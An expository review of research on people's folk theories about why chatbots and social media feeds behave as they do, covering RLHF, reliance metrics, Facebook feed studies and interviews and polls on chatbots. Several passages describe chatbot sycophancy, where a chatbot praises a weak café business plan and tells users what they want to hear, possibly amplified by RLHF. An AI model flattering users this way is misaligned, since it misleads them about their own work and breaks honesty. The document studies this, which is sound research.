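# What people think chatbots are optimized for, and whether it helps them rely on chatbots appropriately

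## Folk theories, training objectives and appropriate reliance

People who use chatbots form their own ideas about why a chatbot answers as it does, usually without knowing how its makers built it. Researchers call these ideas folk theories. Many are about motives, such as the belief that the chatbot wants approval or that the company running it wants attention or money. These beliefs may affect how much people trust a chatbot and whether they check its answers. Whether the beliefs are true and whether they help people tell good answers from bad ones are separate questions.

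Suppose someone who wants to open a café asks a chatbot to assess her business plan. The plan is weak because it assumes the café will be full from the first week and leaves out the rent. The chatbot calls it thoughtful and promising and suggests a few small changes. Three people who see the reply explain it differently. One thinks the chatbot looked up what good business plans contain and found that this one matched. Another thinks its makers trained it to please people. The third thinks it praised the plan because the company wants her to come back and, ideally, subscribe.

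These guesses suggest different next steps. If the owner thinks the chatbot looked something up, it makes sense to ask for the source. If she thinks its makers trained it to please, she could present the plan as a competitor's and see whether the chatbot still praises it. Believing that the company wants her to come back gives her a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't by itself lead her to the missing rent.

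### Motives and mechanisms

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation of how or why a system behaves as it does. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) quotes a definition by the researchers French and Hancock, which adds that the explanation is causal and guides what the user thinks about the system and does with it. Folk theories are not necessarily false, and even a crude one can predict well enough to be useful. They can also change. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), on partly self-driving cars, describes drivers who have to revise their theories when a software update alters how the car behaves.

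An incentive theory is a folk theory that explains behavior by what the system or its maker gains, such as attention, approval or revenue. A mechanism theory explains it by how the system works, for instance by looking up answers or predicting words. The lookup explanation of the café reply is a mechanism theory, and "the company wants her back" is an incentive theory. "Its makers trained it to please" mentions training, but it explains the reply by the approval sought, so it counts as an incentive theory. A person can hold theories of both kinds, and both can be true.

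Neighboring fields have their own terms for ideas close to folk theories. Human-computer interaction researchers usually say "mental model", meaning a person's internal picture of a system that is good enough to work out what would happen if they did something different. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that a mental model need not describe the machinery, since a person can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing the refrigeration cycle. They note that folk theories are broader and include ideas about what a system's builders want. Psychologists also use the term "Theory of Machine", by analogy with the "theory of mind" that people use to guess each other's thoughts. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses that term and notes that most people do not know how companies train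 language models, but that their beliefs about these systems can still shape what they do.

An older distinction separates functional from structural mental models. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines a functional model as knowing how to use something without knowing in detail how it works, and a structural model as a detailed understanding of how and why it works. Someone who knows that a longer prompt gets a more specific answer has a functional model of a chatbot. Someone who knows that the chatbot generates answers piece by piece from learned probabilities has at least the beginnings of a structural model. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to an AI writing assistant, using one video on how to use it and another that also explained how it works. People who saw the fuller video submitted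 letters with more errors.

Mechanism theories are attempts at structural models. Incentive theories don't fit the older scheme well, because a company's reasons for building a product describe neither how to use it nor how it works inside. That may be one reason research on explanations has covered mechanisms more than motives.

Kulesza and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation's soundness, which is how far what it states is true of the system, and its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. The distinction also applies to folk theories. "It was trained to please" could be entirely sound but too incomplete to help a user judge the chatbot's next answer.

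### How companies build a chatbot

To judge these theories one needs to know roughly what happens in training.

It begins with text. A company collects an enormous quantity of it, and a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and nudges the numbers so that this token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole collection, the quantity that training pushes up is

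$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers. The result is a system that continues text. Given the café plan, it might continue with another page of the plan, or with a bank's letter turning it down. Nothing in this objective refers to a user, let alone a pleased one.

Next, the company trains the model on example conversations in which a person or another model has written the kind of answer the company wants. The calculation is the same as before, but the text now shows an assistant answering requests, so the model learns to answer them too.

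After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training in which people's ratings of answers become a score, and the model changes so as to raise that score. In its standard form it goes like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one, usually with guidelines from the company. Raters do this many thousands of times.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the scores have to fit the rule
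$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$
If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. With a lead of two points it is 88%.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as, since otherwise it tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly.

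The last step amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

that is, the average score of answers $y$ to requests $x$, minus a charge for the distance between the new model $\pi$ and the earlier one $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the charge is.

Training could produce flattery without anyone intending it. If raters who compare two assessments of a weak plan tend to pick the kinder one, the reward model learns to score kindness higher, and the third step makes kind answers more common. The result is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user when the facts do not warrant it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that RLHF can amplify sycophancy.

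Several other training methods are related to RLHF. Some adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model. Others have a second AI system rate the answers according to written principles. For mathematics and programming, companies often use a program that checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A current chatbot has typically been trained with more than one of these methods, so it is a simplification to speak of a single training objective. The lookup theory is also partly right, because many chatbots can search the web while they answer. But a search can't return a verdict on a plan that nobody else has seen, so the model has to generate one.

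### Three meanings of "optimize"

When people talk about what a chatbot "optimizes for", they may mean any of three things.

The **training objective** is the quantity that training adjusts a model to increase, such as the probability of the next token, the score from a reward model, or the share of tests passed. It is a formula that someone wrote into a computer program.

The company's **business goal** is what it hopes to gain from the product, such as subscriptions, advertising revenue, or a good reputation with corporate customers. People at the company have this goal, but the model need not contain any trace of it.

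The **learned behavior** is what the finished model does, including in situations that never came up in training. People find out what it is by testing the model.

A company's goals can differ from its training objective. It might sincerely want frank assessments, because flattery would drive away business customers, and still train on ratings that reward praise. Or it might care a great deal about return visits but train on raters' choices between two answers, which don't measure whether users come back. It could close that gap by training on signals from its own users. The training objective also doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. A model that learned to be thorough and one that learned to praise people who sound invested in their idea might score the same on the training examples and behave differently only on a plan unlike any of them.

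The claim that a chatbot is "optimized for engagement" could be about its training objective, the company that makes it, or how it tends to behave, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Training documents bear on the first and company finances on the second, but only tests of the model can settle the third. The third matters most for the café owner, but she is least able to observe it because she sees only the reply to her own plan, not the reply a better plan would have received.

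### Trust, reliance and oversight

The terms for how people use a machine's advice come largely from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, begins with examples of two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting what it can do "disuse".

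Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behavior of using the machine or following its advice. Beliefs influence trust, trust influences intentions, and intentions lead to behavior unless something gets in the way, as it often does. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The café owner may distrust the praise but go ahead anyway because hiring an accountant costs money.

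High trust does not necessarily mean poor monitoring. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman with automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, and people who scored low caught 18.7%. This is one experiment, and Lee and See call its result unexpected, but it is a good reason not to infer reliance from a trust questionnaire.

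Trust can also be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse, poor calibration and poor resolution. Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches its capability. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts every answer 80%, from a system that is right 80% of the time, has the right level of trust on average but no resolution.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that trust rests on: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers made it). Under purpose they include the perception that the other party means well and whether it has a motive to lie. Mechanism theories look like beliefs about process, and incentive theories like beliefs about purpose. Lee and See do not draw that connection, and they were writing about autopilots and industrial controllers. Still,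 their scheme has a category for incentive theories, which the division into functional and structural models lacks.

Oversight behavior is what a user does to control errors: checking sources, testing, editing, overriding or asking again. It differs from reliance because a person can accept an answer with or without checking it, and an acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 chatbot users about double-checking information, asking for a better version, telling the chatbot it is wrong, and approving actions before the chatbot takes them. About two thirds or more reported each behavior. Pyae found essentially no correlation between general trust and double-checking (r = 0.01, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.17). The respondents were mostly students, many of them in computing, and the survey measured each concept with a single question,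 so it could easily have missed a weak link. Still, these answers don't support the older expectation that people who trust more check less.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. There are two ways to miss it, each with its own rate:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice given}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice given}}$$

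A third quantity, discrimination, captures how well people tell right advice from wrong:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{all right advice given}} - \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice given}}$$

This equals 100 percentage points minus the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance. It is 100 points for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin.

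Suppose an experimenter warns people that chatbots tend to flatter. Without the warning, people accept 60% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice. With it, they accept 50% of wrong advice and 80% of right advice. With a different warning, they accept 40% and 85%.

| | No warning | Warning | A better warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 80% | 85% |
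| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points | 45 points |

A report on the first warning could truthfully announce that it reduced over-reliance by ten points. But acceptance of right advice fell by ten points as well, and discrimination stayed at 30. People relied less, and no better. (Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgments of this kind, has its own measure of discrimination, and on that scale the warned group does slightly worse: 0.84 against 1.03. Either way there is no improvement.)

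The general wariness created by the first warning therefore helps people when the adviser is usually wrong and hurts them when it is usually right. In an example with 100 pieces of advice, a decision is good if the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. When half the advice is wrong, people make 65 good decisions with or without the warning. When only 20 pieces are wrong, the warning reduces good decisions from 80 to 74. When 80 are wrong, it increases them from 50 to 56.

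Someone who believes the incentive theory that "the chatbot flatters people" has reason to discount all its praise, but the belief doesn't help them identify undeserved praise because it applies equally to strong and weak plans. To help people tell good answers from bad ones, the belief has to indicate which answers are more suspect (for example, verdicts on the user's own work more than currency conversions) or prompt a check that exposes the error.

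In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) already separate how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They argue that the usual definitions can lead to contradictory readings of the same experiment. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests under-reliance, because they would have done better by always following the AI. But in several such studies, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance by the usual definition. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. "Discrimination loss" is the payoff a person loses by following the AI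 on the wrong occasions, given how often they follow it. Measuring the loss in payoffs gives more weight to mistakes with worse consequences. The difference in percentage points is cruder, but it requires only two acceptance rates.

Another objection is that people can be counted as having "accepted right advice" when the advice had no effect on them, as when the café owner already thinks her plan needs a line for rent and the chatbot agrees. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, report this criticism from Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed looking only at cases where the person answers first and the AI then disagrees. They measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right hold firm against incorrect advice. Ten of the 22 studies take this approach, and ten use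 the simpler rates. Papers can also use the same term for different calculations, so their percentages are not always comparable. For example, the formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix divides by all cases of initial disagreement, not by all cases of wrong advice.

These formulas are hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the measures were developed for systems that give a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot's answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and the user may rewrite half of it, ask again, or adopt its framing of the problem without accepting any particular claim. For personal advice, there may be no agreed right answer. Experimenters often get around this by planting known errors or using questions with definite answers, which makes the rates computable but the tasks less like the café owner's situation.

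With those limits, the test from the 60/50 and 90/80 example applies to every experiment in the following sections. The test is whether discrimination rose or people just accepted less. It requires both acceptance rates, but researchers do not always publish both. In Raees and Papangelis's review, five of the 13 studies that measured over-reliance did not also measure under-reliance.

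## Studies of how people explain social media feeds

Research on folk theories of algorithms began with Facebook's News Feed, which launched in 2006 and shows users a stream of updates when they open the site. A ranking program shows users only some of their friends' posts, and in the early 2010s many users didn't know that it left any out.

### Showing people what Facebook hid

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) brought 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, into a laboratory. They asked each one to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted a story visible to all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) said it would. When these participants missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

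The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had written for the study. One column listed everything the participant's friends had posted over a week or less, and a second listed only what Facebook had shown. The difference in length astonished 15 of the unaware participants. Eleven found that they had misjudged particular friends. Seven of them had assumed that these friends didn't post, and the participant whose words became the paper's title had taken a friend's silence to mean that they weren't close. So some people who didn't know about the algorithm explained missing posts by guessing at their friends' motives.

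Nineteen participants were annoyed or angry at what they had missed. Many became less upset as they scrolled, because much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and exchanges between other people, and 21 came to appreciate the filtering. When allowed to rearrange the feed, participants changed the visibility level of 43% of their friends but only 17% of the posts.

Later papers often repeat the 62.5% figure, but it is an unreliable estimate for Facebook users in general. Even a random sample of 40 would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 76%, and this sample wasn't random. The figure is also old, since the sessions ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. In Rader and Gray's survey of 464 Facebook users, published in 2015, about three quarters said that the feed did not show them everything their friends posted. That suggests wider awareness of the ranking,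 but the two results are compatible, since a person can believe that posts go missing because friends restrict who sees them, or because the feed moves too fast, without suspecting that a program ranks anything. *Why do people resist algorithms?*, a study of short-video users, cites later surveys in which most respondents said they were aware of algorithms, though to varying degrees.

Eslami and colleagues found that participants who knew Facebook filtered their feed visited the site more often than those who didn't (27 times a day on average, against seven). Every participant who knew about the filter had also used at least one setting to adjust the feed. The two groups did not differ noticeably in years of membership, number of friends or the share of posts that Facebook let through. The researchers conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover its algorithm. It is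 also possible that awareness leads to engagement, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look for the settings.

### From mechanisms to motives

As they paged through FeedVis, participants guessed aloud at Facebook's rules. In 2016 Eslami and colleagues published *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a catalogue of ten folk theories from interviews with 40 users. Under the "personal engagement" theory, the more you like and comment on someone's posts, the more of them you see. Other theories were that widely liked posts are shown to more people, that Facebook favors people similar to you, that it favors some formats over others, or that the selection is random. Nearly all of these are mechanism theories, concerned with what the program counts and much less with what Facebook gains.

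Explanations that mention motives are easier to find in studies that asked more open questions. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from 3,375 people, then used factor analysis on ratings from another 1,547 to see which metaphors went together. One resulting theory was that the feed is a "corporate black box". Ytre-Arne and Moe (2021) sorted Norwegians' open-ended survey answers about algorithms into five theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. The exploitative theory is an incentive theory, in which companies use algorithms to profit from people's data and attention.

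People can also base a theory of how a feed works on a theory of the company's incentives. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about the platform they posted to most. One Instagram user argued that celebrities and verified accounts must rank near the top because Instagram earns money from them. The user could in principle check this prediction against the posts that appear.

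The exploitative theory is also roughly right for feeds. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune feeds to increase measures such as session length and return visits because these are proxies for attention they can sell to advertisers. The business goal is close to the quantity the system optimizes, so a user who says "it wants to keep me here" describes both fairly well.

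Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States and described an "identity strainer" theory, the belief that TikTok's algorithm suppresses content connected with marginalized social identities. This theory could be about mechanism or motive, depending on whether the user thinks the company intends the suppression.

### Where the theories come from

People often start trying to explain a feed when something in it surprises them. Bucher (2016) opens with Jessa, who had been sleeping on a leaking air mattress while her boyfriend looked at mattresses on Amazon. One morning a mattress ad appeared in her Facebook feed. Nothing in the ad explained how it had reached her, so she had to come up with an explanation herself. In a 2026 experiment on a made-up dating website, people's trust in the site's algorithm and their wish to know how it worked both depended on whether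 it met, exceeded or fell short of their expectations, according to Penn State, whose researchers worked on the study.

People also work out that a feed is filtered by making comparisons. Twelve of the 15 aware participants in the FeedVis study had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. One had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 ever appeared. Seven reasoned that there were so many posts that something had to be filtering them. The participants who ran Facebook pages for a business or group saw statistics on how many people each post reached, and they inferred that their personal posts must also reach some friends and miss others.

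Only three of the 15 aware participants had learned of the algorithm from news articles or other people. DeVito and colleagues found a larger role for outside sources. Of their 28 interviewees, 89% drew on the platform itself, but half combined what they saw there with press reports or conversations. One woman had noticed as a teenager that strangers' posts appeared when a friend commented on them, but she became confident that likes and comments mattered only after her boyfriend, who had read a post about it on Reddit, confirmed it. Press coverage can also spread a theory before anyone has used the system. In 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In 2017 DeVito and two colleagues, who call the report false, analyzed 102,827 of the tweets. They found that people mostly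 objected because the change violated their expectations of what Twitter would be, and that those with more detailed theories made more specific complaints.

To test how firmly people hold these theories, DeVito and colleagues had participants arrange cards showing the factors they thought the platform used, then gave them new cards with factors that other people had mentioned. The researchers judged 60.7% of the theories malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant tripled the number of factors in their model, while another rejected every new card and said that personal observation was enough. The rigid theories tended to rest on what people had seen on the platform, with little outside influence. This suggests that experience alone may not correct a mistaken theory, although the sample was small and young, and accepting a card from an interviewer is weak evidence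 that someone has changed their mind.

### What people do with them

People act on these theories. Some participants in the FeedVis study who knew about the algorithm withheld likes to see less of certain friends, and a few commented on their own posts to get them into more people's feeds. Eslami and colleagues also cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook favored commercial keywords, and users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because many other users liked them.

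Two to six months after the sessions, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had begun to manipulate their feeds, 13 of them by using settings they had never tried. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for instance by visiting a friend's page so that the friend would reappear in the feed. Three used Facebook less, including one who had left because she felt that Facebook had lied to her. Satisfaction with the feed had stayed the same or risen for 24 of the 30. These results are self-reported, there was no control group, and the participants had spent up to three hours thinking about their feeds during the sessions.

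A theory can be wrong about how a system works and still be useful. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories" about how it works* describes a 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people thought, correctly, that a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others thought it worked like a valve, so that turning it further would bring more heat. Both groups could keep a house warm. One of DeVito and colleagues' interviewees, a student who had recently moved from India, believed that hashtags mainly determined who saw an Instagram post. The student started using them and reported more attention from the intended audience. The theory served the student's purpose, even if something else caused the increase.

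Users can seldom run a clean test of how a feed works, because they can't hold everything else on their account constant. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced a way to operate TikTok accounts under controlled conditions and send chosen signals to the app. TikTok's feed responded both to explicit signals and to implicit ones, such as how long the account watched a video, which supports the general idea that behavior shapes the feed. The most effective explicit way to stop unwanted videos was to mark them "Not Interested", but TikTok buries that option in its menus, so a user with a correct theory of the feed could still fail to find it.

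### Explaining the feed to its users

If people form their theories from limited information, a platform could tell them how the feed works. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment that compared explanations of what Facebook's News Feed does, how it does it, why it does it, and what its objective is. The experiment measured how each explanation affected people's beliefs and judgments.

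All the explanations made people more aware of how the system works and helped them decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations helped less with judging whether the system's output was correct and whether its behavior was sensible and consistent.

The pattern makes sense because Rader and colleagues gave participants a general explanation of the News Feed, as *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) points out. Someone who learns that Facebook ranks posts by predicted interest can guess that liking a post will have consequences, but she can't tell from that explanation whether Facebook was wrong to hide a particular post from her brother. Rader and colleagues did not measure reliance.

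Explaining a system by its purpose can also mislead users. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments on algorithmic decisions, not feeds. People who were told the algorithm's purpose judged it fair, even when it pursued a fair goal by an unfair method. Companies are happy to announce the purpose in this kind of explanation, whereas an incentive theory usually involves a purpose they would rather not mention. Both can lead users to judge a decision by the goal behind it, favorably in the first case and unfavorably in the second, without looking at how the system reached it.

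Some of the platforms' own explanations have also been inaccurate. In 2017 Facebook offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button on ads. Researchers ran controlled ad campaigns, so that they knew the true targeting, and compared it with Facebook's explanations. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, according to Privacy International's summary of the research in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. Instagram and LinkedIn now attach similar notes to some recommended posts, according to *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025).

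*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports an experiment that gave Facebook users a simple interface prompting them to choose actively which news to follow. The partisan slant of their news fell, and the change persisted. When the prompt also included information, the reliability of their news improved substantially. Participants benefited without having to work out Facebook's motives. The experiment measured the actual mix of news on people's accounts, so it is better evidence about behavior than most feed studies.

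### Telling teenagers who profits

The best evidence that exposing a commercial motive can change behavior comes from an experiment on students' food choices in a school cafeteria. Health lessons tend to work poorly on adolescents, perhaps because being told what to eat feels condescending. *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, a review of research on adolescent development, describes a preregistered, randomized field experiment that instead presented healthy eaters as independent thinkers who stand up to the junk food industry. Students' daily choices in the cafeteria improved substantially.

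Bryan, Yeager and Hinojosa published the trial in 2019. The lesson framed food marketing as manipulation and appealed to teenagers' sense of justice and their wish for autonomy from adults. It weakened automatic positive associations with junk food marketing in both boys and girls, but only the boys made better choices in the cafeteria. Both effects lasted at least three months.

Galla and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to social media in two preregistered experiments with 2,733 American high school students. One message described the benefits of using social media less. Another presented self-control as a way to assert one's autonomy and oppose an injustice. Students who received the second message were more motivated to limit their use than those who received the first message or none, and in one of the experiments they were more aware of "addictive" design features three months later.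 Greater motivation and awareness do not necessarily mean less time on an app. In the interview study *How do Norwegian adolescents experience the role of social media*, adolescents already wanted to be less preoccupied with social media but struggled to manage it. The study concludes that efforts to regulate use should not depend on teenagers' self-control.

Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of the incentive theory. Students learned both that a company was trying to manipulate them and that resisting would make them the kind of person their peers respect. Telling them only that snack companies want to make money might have had no effect. An adult who reads that a chatbot's maker profits from return visits learns about the incentive but gets no appeal to independence.

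Avoiding junk food in a cafeteria is also much easier than judging a chatbot's answer. A student can see which item is the bag of chips, so the lesson only has to give a reason to leave it there, and nobody counts it as an error if the student refuses every bag. A chatbot's bad answers are mixed in with its good ones, so a user who refuses them all loses the good ones too. Users may already be suspicious in general. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) cites survey research by Fletcher and Nielsen that found a "generalized skepticism" about how news gets selected.

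### From selecting posts to making claims

Some of these findings should carry over to chatbots, which users sometimes compare with feeds built to hold their attention. People will probably form theories when a chatbot surprises them, borrow explanations from the press and their friends, and act on their conclusions. But they may have less evidence to work with. A Facebook user can find a post the feed left out by visiting a friend's page. A chatbot user can ask a question again, but the two answers may differ because of chance or a change in wording, and neither shows what the chatbot would have told someone else.

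Feed users and chatbot users also differ in what they can judge for themselves. FeedVis worked because participants could look at a hidden post and know at once whether they would have wanted it. The café owner can't tell whether her plan will work, which is why she asked the chatbot. If a program showed her a flattering assessment beside a harsh one, as FeedVis showed two feeds side by side, she would learn that the chatbot could have answered differently, but not which assessment was right.

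A feed's ranking program only selects which posts to show, and any false claim in a post comes from the person who wrote it, whereas a chatbot writes the claims itself. A chatbot also selects what to include. Leaving the rent out of its assessment of the café plan is rather like a feed hiding a friend's post, except that no finite list exists of everything the chatbot might have mentioned. "They show me this because it keeps me here" can fully explain why a post appeared in a feed, and a user who dislikes the reason can scroll past. The same kind of explanation for a chatbot's answer doesn't settle whether the answer is true.

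## Interviews, polls and forum posts about chatbots

Researchers study beliefs about chatbots mostly by interviewing people, polling them and reading what they post online. People asked how a chatbot works often say that it looks things up, and most people polled about AI companies express distrust. Fewer studies record people explaining a chatbot's answers by what its maker gains. Users give such explanations most clearly when they talk about flattery.

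### What people tell interviewers

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzes focus groups in which people without technical training discussed chatbots. It sorts their folk theories into three areas: where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it produces answers, what it is like, and what users expect from it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", experimenting with chatbots, and comparing them to familiar objects. Any of these can mislead. For example, someone who thinks "machine learning" means that the chatbot learns from every conversation might expect a correction made today to hold tomorrow. Li and colleagues conclude that the theories shape how people use chatbots, but focus groups can only record what people say they do.

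An Indian interviewee in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. CNTI, which researches news and technology, interviewed adults in India and the United States who used chatbots at least once a week and kept up with the news. Participants shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. Most took the links that came with an answer as proof that it was accurate, and few checked them every time. One American saw no need to double-check because it was always possible to do so.

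The library theory makes that reasoning look sounder than it is, because a link would show where an answer came from if the chatbot had copied it from the linked page. In fact, the chatbot writes the answer itself, so the answer can differ from the page, and readers have to open the page to find out.

The same interviewees, in both countries, complained of bias, commercial interests and sensationalism in the news. They were much more forgiving of chatbots, and some used them to escape biased media, although companies train the models partly on what those media publish. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information. But at least one interviewee worried that a chatbot might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. CNTI deliberately gives no counts, so the interviews show the range of views but not how common each one is.

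People can also think of a chatbot as neutral and flattering at the same time. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Most were young and lived in British cities. They kept diaries about their conversations for two weeks and then gave interviews. Some called AI objective and unbiased without elaborating on why, though a few attributed this to AI not being human. Half of the 24 worried about sycophancy. One participant, whom the researchers call April, felt safe from judgment because AI has no opinions of its own, but also said it wants to tell you what you want to hear.

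April's two beliefs can both be true, since a chatbot could have no view of its own and still lean toward the user's. But when April asks who was right in an argument with a friend, the first belief is a reason to accept the answer and the second is a reason to doubt it.

Another participant, Owen, said AI may comfort people and go along with them because a company would lose customers if its product kept opposing them. River said getting people to use a technology as much as possible often conflicts with their well-being. Eight participants complained more broadly about the companies, for example that they care only about profit or are racing to build the best AI.

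Despite these suspicions, people still trusted chatbots, at least to a degree. Twenty-one of the 24 said they felt in control of the conversation, and most said they judged the answers for themselves. One said they trusted the AI more when they gave it specific instructions, because they had told it how to respond. That is a poor reason for more trust if the worry is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

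People may be less likely to suspect a motive if they don't picture a company. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 Americans go through the steps of booking a hotel with two chatbots, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gemini searched using Google Hotels, and ChatGPT used the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information went. The researchers found four mental models.

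| What the participant thought the chatbot did | With Gemini | With ChatGPT | Trust in the parent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the main part in the booking and exchanged data with its parent company | 4 | 0 | Did not extend to the chatbot |
| Passed information to its parent company, which arranged the booking | 4 | 0 | Extended to the chatbot |
| Was the same thing as its parent company | 4 | 0 | Extended to the chatbot |
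| Sent the request straight to the booking service | 9 | 21 | Did not arise, because the company was not in the picture |

Some of the participants who pictured Google behind Gemini had theories about Google's incentives. One expected Google to suggest Google Hotels because it wanted her to book there. Another said that Google stores people's data to sell them more, and quoted the saying that if you're not paying, you're the product. But participants who saw Gemini and Google as one thing weren't always suspicious. One was comfortable giving Gemini payment details because she already knew Google, while another refused because of Google's record on privacy.

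With ChatGPT, all 21 participants left OpenAI out of the data flow, and they generally trusted that arrangement more. OpenAI also has commercial interests, but the participants weren't thinking about the company. The interviews took place while Google was changing its chatbot's name from Bard to Gemini, so people may now think less about Google or more about OpenAI. The interviews were also about the safety of personal data, and someone can trust a company with a credit card number without trusting its chatbot's judgment.

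An interviewer can also prompt people to make up a theory on the spot. Someone who has never wondered where a chatbot sends information will still draw something if a researcher asks them to. Volpato and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Many of their participants said that users bear the main responsibility when things go wrong, but most had understood the question to be about a generic user. They might have answered differently about a harmful reply to themselves.

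### What polls count

Polls can estimate how common a belief is, provided that the pollster has thought to offer it as an option.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the full dataset, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% thought it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, the option closest to how a language model works. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

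Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. People who knew about Facebook's ranking program visited the site more often than those who didn't, but frequent chatbot users don't seem to learn how chatbots produce their answers, perhaps because a fluent answer looks the same whether a program found it or wrote it.

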